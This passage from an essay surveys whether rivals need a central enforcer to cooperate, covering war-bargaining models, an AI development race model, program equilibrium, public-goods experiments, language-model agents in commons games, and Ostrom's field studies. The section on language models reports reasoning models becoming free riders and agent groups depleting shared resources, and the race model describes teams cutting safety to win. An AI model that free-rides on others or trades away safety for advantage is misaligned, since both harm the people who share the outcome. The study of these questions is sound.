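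A rising power can sometimes remove the danger on its own. Under the old European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. Making concessions in small steps can also help. Powell describes another model by Fearon, in which two states bargain over land that adds to the military strength of whoever holds it. They never fight as long as each transfer shifts power only slightly, but a transfer that shifts it sharply, such as a mountain pass, can lead to war. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin a few tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

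Powell also finds that war can start without any shift of power. Suppose two rivals must spend a combined 15 percent of their resources on arms every year to deter each other, while a war would destroy 10 percent but let the winner disarm. If they are very patient, at least one of them prefers war. President Eisenhower similarly wrote in 1953 that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. An agreement that let both sides safely spend less would remove this motive for war.

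### What an enforcer would need to do

The argument from shifting power supports an enforcer only if all of these conditions hold:

1. One side is about to lose a good deal of power, or will lose it by letting the other strike first.
2. The resulting gain to its rival is larger than what both would save by avoiding war.
3. The rival cannot make up for this in advance, either by paying enough now or by giving away some of its new strength.
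4. Fighting now would settle the matter for a long time.
5. Nobody can make the rival pay enough for breaking its promise later.

Even then, the enforcer does not have to be a world government. In the two-year example, the declining power needs the whole territory this year and a little more than 0.3 next year. Without enforcement, its rival could break the promise and give it only 0.1 next year, gaining just over 0.2. A trade penalty larger than that gain would keep the peace, but only if other states could still impose it after the rival had grown stronger.

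If independent powers could not solve coordination problems themselves, they would need a central authority with superior force, and would have to trust it. Powell finds the same mechanism in models of coups and civil wars, which happen under a government. For example, a weak government may promise rebels a share of power and take it back after recovering. Powell cites Fearon's count that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years.

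Setting up the authority could also start a war. A state that hands over its weapons loses power suddenly, and that kind of shift makes fighting attractive. A great power that expected the others to unite under one command might attack them before that happened.

The models treat each state as a single rational actor. Powell relaxes this in one case and finds that leaders may choose a war that is bad for their country if winning would help them stay in office. *War Is in the Error Term* objects that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. Fearon accepts that secrecy and the lack of a ruler over states are always present, so they can't explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not. His models are better at identifying situations where an enforcer could help than at estimating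 how often they arise.

### The security dilemma

States may arm against each other even if all of them only want to be safe. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself tend to make others less secure. The others respond by arming too, and the first state may end up no safer.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, explains why this problem is worse at some times than at others. He uses the prisoner's dilemma to show that cooperation is more likely when being exploited costs little, exploiting others gains little, and each side expects the other to cooperate. He also identifies two features of weapons and geography that matter: whether defence is easier than attack, and whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Together they give four possible worlds, which one can describe roughly like this:

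| | Others can tell defence from attack | Others cannot tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Defence is easier** | States can protect themselves without alarming anyone | New arms cause alarm, but rivals can restore their safety fairly cheaply |
| **Attack is easier** | Offensive preparations give others some warning | States that want only safety must still threaten their neighbours |

The search for safety leads almost inevitably to an arms race in only one of the four worlds, the bottom right-hand one. None of the four has a ruler, so the lack of one cannot by itself explain the difference. States can also move to a different world if the technology allows it, for example by building fortifications instead of tanks.

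Fearon adds that an arms race does not by itself explain a war. If a state expected its new weapons to provoke an attack, it should have been willing to bargain over them. If it didn't expect this, we still need to explain why its rival could not warn it convincingly. He agrees that weapons which favour the defender help keep the peace, because they widen the range of deals that neither side would break by attacking. But he notes that "offensive advantage" can also mean that wars are more likely to end in total victory or total defeat, which might make states that care mainly about survival more reluctant to fight.

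### Racing when haste is dangerous

Rivals can also cause a disaster without fighting. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams racing to build the first very powerful artificial intelligence. A team can move faster by taking less care, but everyone may suffer if the winner has been careless. The same mathematics would apply to any invention with these features.

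In the model, each team has a random level of skill between 0 and *m* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster, so a level of 0.8 leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each of the others gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 1, a team regards a rival's victory as no better than disaster, and when *e* is 0, it doesn't care who wins.

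Suppose that nobody knows any team's skill, not even their own, and that all *n* teams start with the same safety level *s*. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *x*, its chance of winning rises by *x*/*m*, and a win is worth *es* more to it than a rival's win. But there was already a chance of 1/*n* that it would win, and in that case its victory is now worth *x* less. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*m* = 1/*n*, so that

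*s* = *m*/(*ne*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with *m*, because when differences in skill decide the race, cutting corners gains a team less.

What the teams know also matters. If each knows its own skill, the less skilled teams take more risks to make up for it. If all the skills are public, the leading team can be only as careful as its lead over the second team allows. The model gives these chances of disaster, assuming in the last column that the leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it:

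| Race | Nobody knows any skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *m* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *m* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The percentages illustrate the model and are not forecasts. In every row, ignorance is safest. This is awkward for arms control, which usually depends on rivals learning more about each other. But the bottom row shows that making everything public is sometimes safer than letting each team know only its own skill. Adding a team can also lower the risk. If each team knows its own skill, *m* is 1 and *e* is only 0.1, a third team lowers the risk from about 39 to 38 percent, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two.

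Like Hanson's model of space settlement, this one leaves out agreements, so it cannot show that the teams need a ruler. In the top row, where neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each team's expected payoff is 0.25 if they race and 0.5 if both choose full safety. If one then secretly cut its safety to about 0.82, its expected payoff would rise to 0.54. A penalty worth 5 percent of the prize would deter it if inspectors caught every violation. With five teams, the best way to cheat raises a team's expected payoff from 0.2 to about 0.36, so the penalty would have to be at least 16 percent of the prize. It would also have to be in place before the race ended, because the winner might be too powerful to punish.

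The teams could instead agree to share the benefits, which would reduce *e*. In the bottom row, this makes the race completely safe if no team knows its own skill or the others'. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share, even though it might no longer need the others' goodwill. As in the example of the declining power, a deal that would benefit everyone fails if no one can hold the stronger side to it.

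In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges uses a model in which the main problem is choosing an agreement, not preventing cheating. Two developers know that their separately built systems could end up in a ruinous conflict, and both want to make the systems compatible or build one together. But each prefers a different agreement, like two friends who would rather go to a concert together than alone but disagree about which one. If one developer is clearly ahead and chooses first, the other does best to go along. If they are close and choose at the same time, they may fail to agree. Once they agree, neither gains by leaving, so they need no enforcer. A joint system would remove the conflict between two systems, but the developers would still have to bargain over whose goals it should serve.

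### Substitutes for an enforcer

Rivals who don't trust each other's promises may be able to back them with something they would lose by breaking them. Assadi discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and colleagues that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and forfeit them if they cheat. Peace treaties could in principle use the same method. In the two-year example, the rising power gains just over 0.2 by breaking its promise, so a deposit of 0.25 would be enough to prevent the war.

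However, somebody has to hold the deposit. The declining power would be a poor choice, since it would gain by falsely claiming a violation. A neutral state might be better, but the rising power might later be able to threaten it. Assadi notes that cryptographic escrow services, which use software in place of a trusted bank, already exist. Their typical users so far have been criminals, but the services might one day be robust enough for governments. Even then, a deposit, like a tariff, would not deter a state that expected cheating to bring it permanent dominance.

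A rival holding a hostage has less reason to invent a violation than one holding money as security. If a ruler sends a child to live at a rival's court, the child is precious to the ruler but worth little to the rival. The arrangement fails if the ruler values victory more than the child, or if the rival is unwilling to harm the child.

A more speculative idea, which Assadi takes from Bostrom and Shulman, is that rivals could together build machines, or "treaty bots", to enforce their agreements. Such a machine could not be intimidated or bribed, and each side could inspect the design before switching it on. The states would remain independent if the machine could only release or destroy a deposit, but a machine that could overpower any of them on any matter would be a singleton, even if no person controlled it.

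Computer programs might be able to make binding commitments without a separate machine to enforce them. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out the theory in *Program equilibrium* (2004), for games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. In the arms race described earlier, where two powers get 3 each if both hold back and 1 each if both arm, both could submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, arm." Both then hold back and get 3. A power that submitted anything else would face an armed rival and get at most 1. The agreement therefore enforces itself, even though the powers choose only once.

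Tennenholtz showed that such programs can sustain much the same range of outcomes in a single round as the folk theorem allows in repeated play, including bad ones. His simple program is also fragile because it compares text, so two programs that behave the same way but differ by one character would arm against each other. Programs could try to predict each other's behaviour instead, but if each fully simulates the other before it moves, neither ever finishes.

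The more basic requirement is that the program a player shows must be the one that will make the decision. Human governments cannot meet this requirement, since nobody can read a president's intentions the way one reads a program, or stop a successor from changing them. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to do much better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Assadi cites, thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent. If he is right, such agents could form a singleton in the broad sense without any of them ruling the rest.

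Assadi doubts that anyone should be confident of this. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to understand or rewrite than our brains are for us. Reading a program can also give false assurance. Assadi's example comes from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to write code that misbehaves but looks harmless to expert judges. In 2015 the organisers and the Nuclear Threat Initiative set a task based on an imaginary disarmament treaty. The program had to compare an object with a known warhead and report only whether they matched, so that neither side revealed any secrets. The winning entry appeared to work properly but could pass off a fake as a real warhead, so a state could have used it to claim that it was dismantling weapons it was keeping.

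This was a competition and not a real inspection, and mathematical proof that a program meets its specification might have exposed the trick. But even a proof does not help if the two sides have misunderstood what the specification allows. Honest code also does not ensure that two systems will agree. Torges argues that even very intelligent systems may differ about which deals are fair or which threats are bluffs. They could try to agree on a common standard first, but each standard would favour one side, so they would have to bargain over the standard too.

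## Laboratory experiments on cooperation with and without a ruler

Many models of repeated play have two stable outcomes, one in which everybody cooperates and one in which nobody does. The mathematics doesn't show which one real people will reach. Economists have tried to find out by having volunteers play such games for money, and have also tested whether players without a ruler will set one up.

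### The public goods game

Most of these experiments use a version of the common fund described earlier. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or put any number of them into a joint project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. If *g* is a player's own contribution and *G* is the group's total, the player earns

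20 − *g* + 0.4*G*

Four players earn 32 each if they all contribute everything and 20 each if they all contribute nothing. But if one player keeps everything while the other three contribute everything, that player earns 44 and the others earn 24 each.

Contributions usually start fairly high and then fall. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of 12 such experiments, in which players at first contributed an average of 40 to 60 percent of their tokens. In the last round, 73 percent of the 1,042 players contributed nothing.

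Fehr and Gächter suspect that many people are willing to contribute as long as others do, but hate being exploited. The only way they can respond to a free rider is to stop contributing, which hurts the other contributors too. Countries in the treaty example had the same problem, since they could punish a free rider only by giving up cuts that benefited them all.

### Fines between equals

Fehr and Gächter therefore let players fine one another. After each round, players saw what the others had contributed and could give each of them up to ten penalty points. Each point took away 10 percent of the target's income for that round, up to 100 percent. Giving a player one point cost 1 token, and giving ten cost 30. Selfish players who expected no future benefit would never pay to fine anyone, so if everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too, the option to fine would make no difference.

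The fines made a very large difference. The experiment had 112 players. Of these, 72 played in 18 groups whose members changed after every round, and 40 played in ten fixed groups. Everyone played ten rounds with fines and ten without.

| Groups | Fines allowed? | Average contribution, all rounds | Average contribution, last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing | No | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing | Yes | 11.5 | 12.3 |
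| Fixed | No | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed | Yes | 17.0 | 18.2 |

In the fixed groups, 82.5 percent of players contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with fines, while 53 percent of the same players contributed nothing in the last round without them. Fines worked less well in two of the ten groups, which finished with average contributions of only 13.5 and 10.5 tokens.

The high contributions in the last round are surprising because, in the models, cooperation between selfish players breaks down if they know when their dealings will end. These players knew there would be exactly ten rounds, and nobody could gain by fining someone in the tenth. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that free riding makes people angry, and that this anger makes the threat of fines believable. Players were fined more heavily the further their contributions fell below the others' average. In the fixed groups, those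 who contributed at least 14 tokens less than that average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which cost them about two-thirds of their income for the round. In *Altruistic punishment in humans* (2002), Fehr and Gächter found that people would also pay to punish free riders when no two players ever met twice.

A group may not need many such people. In a model by Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, a minority of fair-minded players can keep everyone contributing if fines are possible, but a selfish minority can ruin cooperation if they are not.

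Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, had already questioned whether people need an outside enforcer to keep their promises. The title refers to Hobbes's remark that covenants without the sword are but words. Their players drew on a shared resource. Unlike with a public good, whatever one player took was no longer available to the others. The same people played together without knowing how many rounds there would be, so they also had selfish reasons to cooperate. Groups that could fine one another but not talk gained little after paying for the fines. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own system of fines came close to the best possible result.

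### When the punished can hit back

Players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment were safe from revenge because they could punish one another anonymously, which states can rarely do. Players learned how many punishment points they had received but not who had assigned them, and the screen listed the other players in a random order each round, so nobody could follow one person's behaviour over time.

In 2008 the economist Nikos Nikiforakis tested what happens when players can punish those who had punished them. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, and cooperation broke down. The groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

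Some players also punish people who cooperate. Even in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people who contributed more than average received some penalty points, though far fewer than free riders did. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a similar game with 16 sets of participants around the world and published the results in 2008. In some places, players punished generous contributors as much as free riders, and sometimes this cancelled the benefit of punishment. Punishment of generous contributors was more common in countries where the rule of law was weak.

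An impartial authority might solve both problems. In later work by Fehr, punishment of generous players almost disappeared when judges decided whom to punish. This is some of the best laboratory evidence for not leaving punishment to the parties themselves. But it supports a court more directly than a world government, because independent states could let a court decide who has broken an agreement and then impose the penalty themselves. They might still face retaliation from a powerful offender.

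### Choosing to live under sanctions

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided whether fines were available. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment, run with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, in which the players decided. Seven groups of 12 people played 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each player chose between a community whose members could reward and punish one another and one whose members could not. In the first community, a player could spend 1 unit to take 3 from someone else.

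Only 37 percent of players chose the community with sanctions in the first round. At first they earned less than players in the other community, an average of 38.1 units compared with 44.4, because they spent so much on punishment. From the fifth round on, however, high contributors under sanctions earned more than free riders in the other community. By the last round, 93 percent of players had chosen sanctions and were contributing an average of 19.4 of their 20 units, while the few who remained in the other community contributed nothing.

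A small minority began this change. Gürerk estimates that at least 15.5 percent of the players were "strong reciprocators", who contributed generously and paid to punish those who did not. Many others copied them, and 63 percent of those who moved to the sanctioning community began punishing immediately. Punishing also cost less as fewer players needed to be punished. In the last ten rounds, high contributors who punished earned less than 2 percent below those who did not.

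Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European countries. Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64 percent of players chose sanctions in the last round, and in both Oxford and Warsaw the community with sanctions did not earn significantly more than the one without. But contributions were significantly higher under sanctions in every laboratory. The researchers warn against assuming that the result would hold in places with different cultural traditions, although they cite a similar experiment in Turkey whose results largely agreed with the original.

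People can evidently learn to prefer a system of penalties to none. In a follow-up experiment by Gürerk, players who had seen from earlier results that such a system worked were less reluctant to join a community with punishment, and they reached full cooperation sooner.

Neither community had a ruler, however, since the members punished one another. Each community's project benefited only its own members, so people who left could not keep free riding on it, whereas a country that leaves a climate treaty can.

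### Creating an enforcer when outsiders can free ride

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) tested conditions much closer to those that states face. Groups of four played a public goods game for 20 rounds. At the start of each round, players said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would automatically fine any member who did not contribute everything. The volunteers then voted, and the organisation formed only if all of them agreed. It had no power over players who stayed out, but they still received their share of the public good.

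Suppose the organisation costs 2 tokens a round to run and the other payoffs are those of Fehr and Gächter's game. Without an organisation, selfish players contribute nothing and earn 20 each. Otherwise, the payoffs are:

| Members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.0 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | None outside |

The organisation makes its members better off if three join but worse off if only two do. If all four join, any one of them could gain by leaving, because the other three would still have a reason to continue. So if players care only about their own income, three should form the organisation without the fourth. Barrett's model of treaties leads to the same kind of small coalition.

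The players behaved quite differently. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had created an organisation, and on average about three-quarters of the organisations included everyone. Volunteers often refused to go ahead if somebody had stayed out, even when going ahead would have made them better off. Their resentment of outsiders made the threat to refuse believable, which it would not have been from purely selfish players. In the example, a player who expects the others to refuse without him will join, because he gets 31.5 by joining and only 20, rather than 44, by staying out.

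Players do create an enforcer voluntarily, but they may reject an organisation that leaves outsiders free to exploit its members. Such rejections make full membership more likely, though they also leave some groups with no organisation at all. Kosfeld and colleagues see a parallel in the Kyoto Protocol. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the treaty could succeed without American participation.

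The parallel is less encouraging for large groups. In the example above, each member loses only 3.3 tokens by refusing to form an organisation of three. In the earlier example with 190 countries, each of the 189 members would lose 186.5 by abandoning their treaty because one country had stayed out. That threat would be believable only if the members strongly resented the country that stayed out.

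Leaders with the power to reward or punish may also have to learn how to use it. In another of Gürerk's experiments, each work team had a leader who chose between rewarding team members and punishing them. Almost all the leaders began with rewards, which worked better at first. But cooperation under rewards eventually collapsed, while teams whose leaders punished kept contributing. By the end, most leaders had switched to punishment. The experimenter gave the leaders their authority, so the result doesn't show how a group of equals would find such a leader or remove a bad one.

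### The ruler in the room

Even in experiments where the players have no ruler, the experimenter acts as one by making sure that every fine is paid, reporting contributions accurately and preventing players from stealing each other's tokens. Kosfeld and colleagues explicitly set aside the problem of enforcing the sanctions. The organisation in their experiment always catches cheats, takes no bribes and cannot be overthrown. Their experiment therefore tests whether people will accept an enforcer that is certain to work, but for states a large part of the difficulty is building one that works.

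Players are also much more equal than states. In Gürerk's experiment, any player could spend 1 unit to deduct 3 from any other. A small country that punished a great power might suffer far more harm than it inflicted. No player can destroy another, so these games leave out Bostrom's strongest case, in which a secret violation brings permanent victory.

The stakes were small too. Fehr and Gächter's players earned an average of $34 for about two hours, including $12.50 for turning up. A student's willingness to give up a few tokens to punish a cheat tells us little about whether a government would risk a trade war or armed conflict to do the same. Governments have voters, ministries and long-term interests, and may not act on anger as individuals do.

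Some of these differences make cooperation harder in the laboratory. Many experiments keep players anonymous and prevent them from talking, whereas governments can negotiate for years and usually know whom they are dealing with. The results are therefore useful mainly for testing particular claims about behaviour, such as the claim that nobody will pay to punish others without a selfish reason. They do not provide a success rate applicable to states.

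### A shared catastrophe

The risk of a common disaster can reduce the incentive to free ride, because a free rider may lose everything along with the others. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced a game with this risk in 2008 to study how people might prevent dangerous climate change. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account. If the account reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left; otherwise, a catastrophe may wipe out everyone's savings.

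An equal share of the target is 20 units per player, or 2 a round. A group that meets the target with equal shares keeps 20 units per player. If the risk of catastrophe is 90 percent, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 4 units per player, so it is better to contribute. If the risk is 10 percent, that average is 36, so it is better to take the chance. The two choices have the same expected payoff when the risk is 50 percent.

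*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports that human groups in the original experiment reached the target in half of their games when missing it carried a 90 percent risk of disaster, and in none when the risk was 10 percent. At 10 percent the target was not worth reaching, so missing it was not a failure of coordination. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half the groups missed the target even though this was almost certain to ruin all their members. Players did not gain by free riding if it made their group miss the target, but each could hope that somebody else would make up the shortfall, as in the game of chicken. Communication and inequality between players also affect how often groups succeed.

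Cooperation also depends on whether players know how much they have to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in a 2012 experiment based on the threshold model described earlier. When players knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a catastrophe, most groups prevented it, even if they did not know how bad the catastrophe would be. When players knew only a range within which the threshold lay, cooperation collapsed.

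A world government would not know the threshold either, but it could order everyone to make cuts deep enough to be safe. Other states could do the same with large enough penalties. Enforcement could therefore be an advantage here.

### Language models in the same games

Nobody can yet test Yudkowsky's expectation that sufficiently intelligent agents could act as a single agent, but researchers have begun testing today's language models in the same kinds of games.

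GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, is an influential early example. Agents share a resource, such as a lake of fish, that recovers only if they leave enough of it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a simple version in which the lake holds up to 100 units. Whatever remains after each round doubles, up to that limit, but the stock collapses if it falls below 5. Agents who together take 50 units a round can continue for all 12 rounds and harvest at least 600, compared with 100 if they take everything at once.

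Most groups in the original GovSim experiments destroyed the resource, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), this happened mainly because the models could not work out the long-term consequences of taking too much. These results are weak evidence about the models of 2026, which are much more capable. The failure also differs from free riding, since an agent that doesn't understand the danger may overuse the resource even if it wants to cooperate.

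Letting agents write their own rules can help. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents managing a fishery could propose rules and vote on them, and here too the program enforced whatever they decided. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised by 22.5 percentage points the share of communities in which all five agents survived. It gave no such advantage when there were too few fish to feed all five, but no fishing rule could have kept everyone alive in that case.

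Language models that reason more can still fail to cooperate. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) gave models the same choice that Gürerk's players had, between a community with sanctions and one without. Reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, became free riders. Models may also misjudge how severe a punishment has to be. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), each agent followed a set strategy but could switch to a more successful one. Defectors took over by the second round of switching when the language model set the penalties, but cooperation took over when the researchers set them high enough.

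Huynh and colleagues tested five more recent models in Milinski's catastrophe game. They chose models that companies might use in large numbers rather than the most capable ones. Six copies of the same model played together at 11 levels of risk from zero to certainty, with ten games at each level. A player who always made the best choice for the group would keep 25.5 units on average.

| Model | Average contribution when the risk was zero | Games in which the group reached the target | Average expected payoff |
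|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 5.0 |

Gemini reached the target more reliably than humans did, succeeding every time even when the risk was 90 percent. This doesn't show that it was responding to the risk, because it contributed its equal share at every level, including zero, when there was nothing to prevent. When the researchers asked which strategy would pay more, three of the models usually answered correctly, but they still contributed about the same amount whatever the risk. When the prompt stated that only the player's own payoff mattered, most of the models contributed much less at zero risk, but only GPT-5.6 Luna went from contributing little at low risk to contributing its equal share at high risk.

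Copies of one model can therefore coordinate without an enforcer because they all follow the same habit. This depends on the habit being a good one and on everyone sharing it. Qwen's copies usually contributed 2 units for nine rounds and nothing in the last, so they missed the target by one round's contributions. When one Qwen agent joined five Gemini agents, the group reached the target in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini's copies had contributed exactly what was necessary, whereas groups with models that contributed more than their share could make up the shortfall.

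Huynh and colleagues also simulated agents copying whichever model earned more, a small-scale version of the selection pressure that worries Bostrom. Within a single group, whoever contributes less always earns at least as much as the others, because everyone faces the same catastrophe. In a population of six agents, selection therefore favoured Qwen. When the risk was 90 percent, groups of models selected this way reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of models chosen at random.

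In populations of at least seven or eight agents, selection favoured Gemini instead at moderate and high risk. Agents in these populations played in different groups, so a model that ruined its own group could fall behind models in groups that succeeded. Countries that share one climate are more like the population of six, because there is no separate group for them to fall behind. Unlike the simulated agents, though, countries can see where the competition is leading and make agreements to change it.

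## Field studies of communities that govern shared resources

Field studies show how villagers who share a pasture or a fishery treat their own rules when no experimenter collects the fines. Much more is at stake than in laboratory games, where players share tokens for an hour or two, because villagers may depend on the resource all their lives.

The best-known argument that communities will fail to govern shared resources is the biologist Garrett Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Hardin imagined a pasture open to everyone. Suppose ten herders use it, and each extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass, which all ten bear equally. The owner gains 10 and loses only 2, so he adds the cow. If all ten do the same, each gains 10 and loses 20. Hardin concluded that "ruin is the destination toward which all men rush". A decade later he wrote that the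 only alternatives were private enterprise and socialism, and that people in a crowded world must answer to a coercive force outside themselves, a "Leviathan".

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared many communities and argued that some had managed shared resources without a state takeover or division among owners, while others had failed. She objected to analysts who called either remedy the only one. Their claim is much like the claim that only a singleton can solve global coordination problems, but it applies on a smaller scale, where researchers can check it against many cases.

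### What a ruler has to know

Ostrom began by questioning whether a ruler would solve the herders' problem even in theory. In her version, two herders get 10 each if both limit their herds and 0 each if neither does. If only one overgrazes, that herder gets 11 and the other loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an authority can solve it by fining every overgrazer 2.

But the authority may make mistakes. Suppose the fine is 2, and the authority imposes it on 70 percent of overgrazers and, wrongly, on 30 percent of those who keep to the limit. If a herder's neighbour keeps to the limit, the herder can expect 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 by doing the same and 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 by overgrazing. Both therefore overgraze and end up with an average of −1.4 each, which is worse than with no authority. To deter overgrazing with a fine of 2, the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time. A fine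 of 10 would work even at 70 percent, but herders who obeyed would then lose an average of 3 each to mistaken fines.

In Ostrom's alternative, the two herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They know the pasture and see each other every day, and either can refuse a bad contract. However, her model assumes that the enforcer never fails. It shows that an enforcer can be the herders' employee rather than a Leviathan, but they still need one who can make both of them obey.

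### Taking turns at Alanya

In the early 1970s, about a hundred fishers worked the inshore waters of Alanya, in Turkey, mostly in boats with a crew of two or three. They competed for the best spots, which raised their costs and sometimes led to violence. Members of the local cooperative began to experiment with ways of sharing the sites, and after more than a decade of trial and error the fishers had settled on these rules:

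- Every September, they list all the licensed fishers, whether or not they belong to the cooperative.
- They also list the usable fishing sites by name. The sites are far enough apart that a net at one does not block the fish from the next.
- Each fisher draws lots for a starting site.
- From September to January, each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May, it moves one site west.

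The boats change sites daily because the fish migrate along the coast, and the rotation gives every boat an equal chance at the best sites. It also makes cheating easy to spot. A crew with a turn at a good site will be there early in the morning, so anyone who has sneaked in will meet the crew with the most reason to object. The other fishers support that crew because they want the same protection when their own turn comes. The fishers have settled the few violations at the local coffeehouse.

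Kaivanto (2018) worked out when a lottery of this kind enforces itself. The lottery creates a correlated equilibrium, in which a chance event assigns each player an action and nobody gains by deviating while the others comply. Suppose one site yields 10 and another yields 6, and two boats at the same site split its catch. The boat with the poorer site stays there, since 6 is better than half of 10. If the poorer site yielded only 4, the boat would gain by moving to the better site, where its share would be 5. The lottery is self-enforcing only when the sites do not differ too much. The daily rotation probably helps, because a crew with a bad site today will get better ones later.

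Alanya's lottery is only a limited answer to Hardin. It settles which boat gives way when two want the same site, a conflict close to the game of chicken. Hardin's problem was that too many animals would use the pasture, and Alanya's rules do not limit the number of boats. Ostrom called the arrangement fragile for that reason.

### Taking turns at Valencia

The irrigation canals around Valencia, Spain, are a better test, because there is rarely enough water and every farmer is tempted to take more. Eighty-four farmers from two of the canals met in a monastery in 1435 to approve written rules. Ostrom estimates that farmers in the area have been meeting to make and revise such rules for at least 550 years, and probably close to a thousand.

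When water is low, it passes from farm to farm along the canal. Each farmer may take as much as he needs, as long as he wastes none, but a farmer who isn't ready when it arrives must wait for the next round. So the next farmer in line stands nearby and watches. Guards patrol the canals under an elected official, who must also farm land there. Every Thursday, the officials of seven canals hold a court outside the cathedral, without lawyers, and decide disputes on the spot.

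Books of fines survive from nearby Castellón, which had a similar system. They record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 farmers each had some 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 in all. The books record only about 200 illegal takings, less than 1 percent of that number. Even if the guards missed three of every four thefts, farmers would have passed up about 97 percent of their chances to steal.

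The fines were usually no more than a few pennies, although the rules allowed much larger ones. Ostrom thinks small fines worked because most farmers were willing to obey as long as the others did. A farmer with that attitude needs to know whether the others are obeying, so he has a selfish reason to keep watch. This helps with a problem in the models of cooperation, where everyone would rather leave catching cheats to somebody else. A small fine also reminds an offender that people are watching, without making an enemy of a neighbour who broke the rules in a desperate year.

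Hardin eventually narrowed his claim. In 1998 he wrote that his worst mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged" before "commons".

### Too many nets at Mawelle

In the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle, fishers used nets half a mile long, and the beach had room for only two at a time. They took turns in a fixed order that gave each net a chance at the best hours. Paul Alexander studied the village for two years. Three men were murdered there during his stay, but he never saw a dispute about the order of turns.

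But the fishers could not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so 20 nets had 160. Two brothers who inherited one share between them would each get 1/320 of the catch. If one of them bought a share in a new net, there would be 168 shares, and each brother would have a whole one. Families kept adding nets long after extra nets had stopped increasing the total catch.

A 1933 national law was supposed to limit the nets to those already in use, and officials registered 32. They did not enforce the limit, and by 1945 there were 71. In the 1960s, rival village leaders used their political connections to register 24 more, on top of the 84 then in use. The other fishers tried to keep the newcomers out by restarting the order at net 1 just before the new nets' turn. This led to a brawl at sea in 1966, and the police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets got their turns. In 1971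 the average net was used only seven times.

Mawelle already had an authority above it with police and the power to limit the nets, but politicians used that authority to help their supporters. A stronger authority could have saved the fishery if it had enforced the law.

### Eight principles

Ostrom looked for the rules that successful communities shared. As Acheson (2011) recounts, she found no specific rule that worked in a large number of cases, so she looked for more general features and arrived at eight "design principles":

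1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules for using it suit local conditions and match what users must contribute in work or money.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
4. Those who keep watch are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
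7. Higher levels of government accept the users' right to organise.
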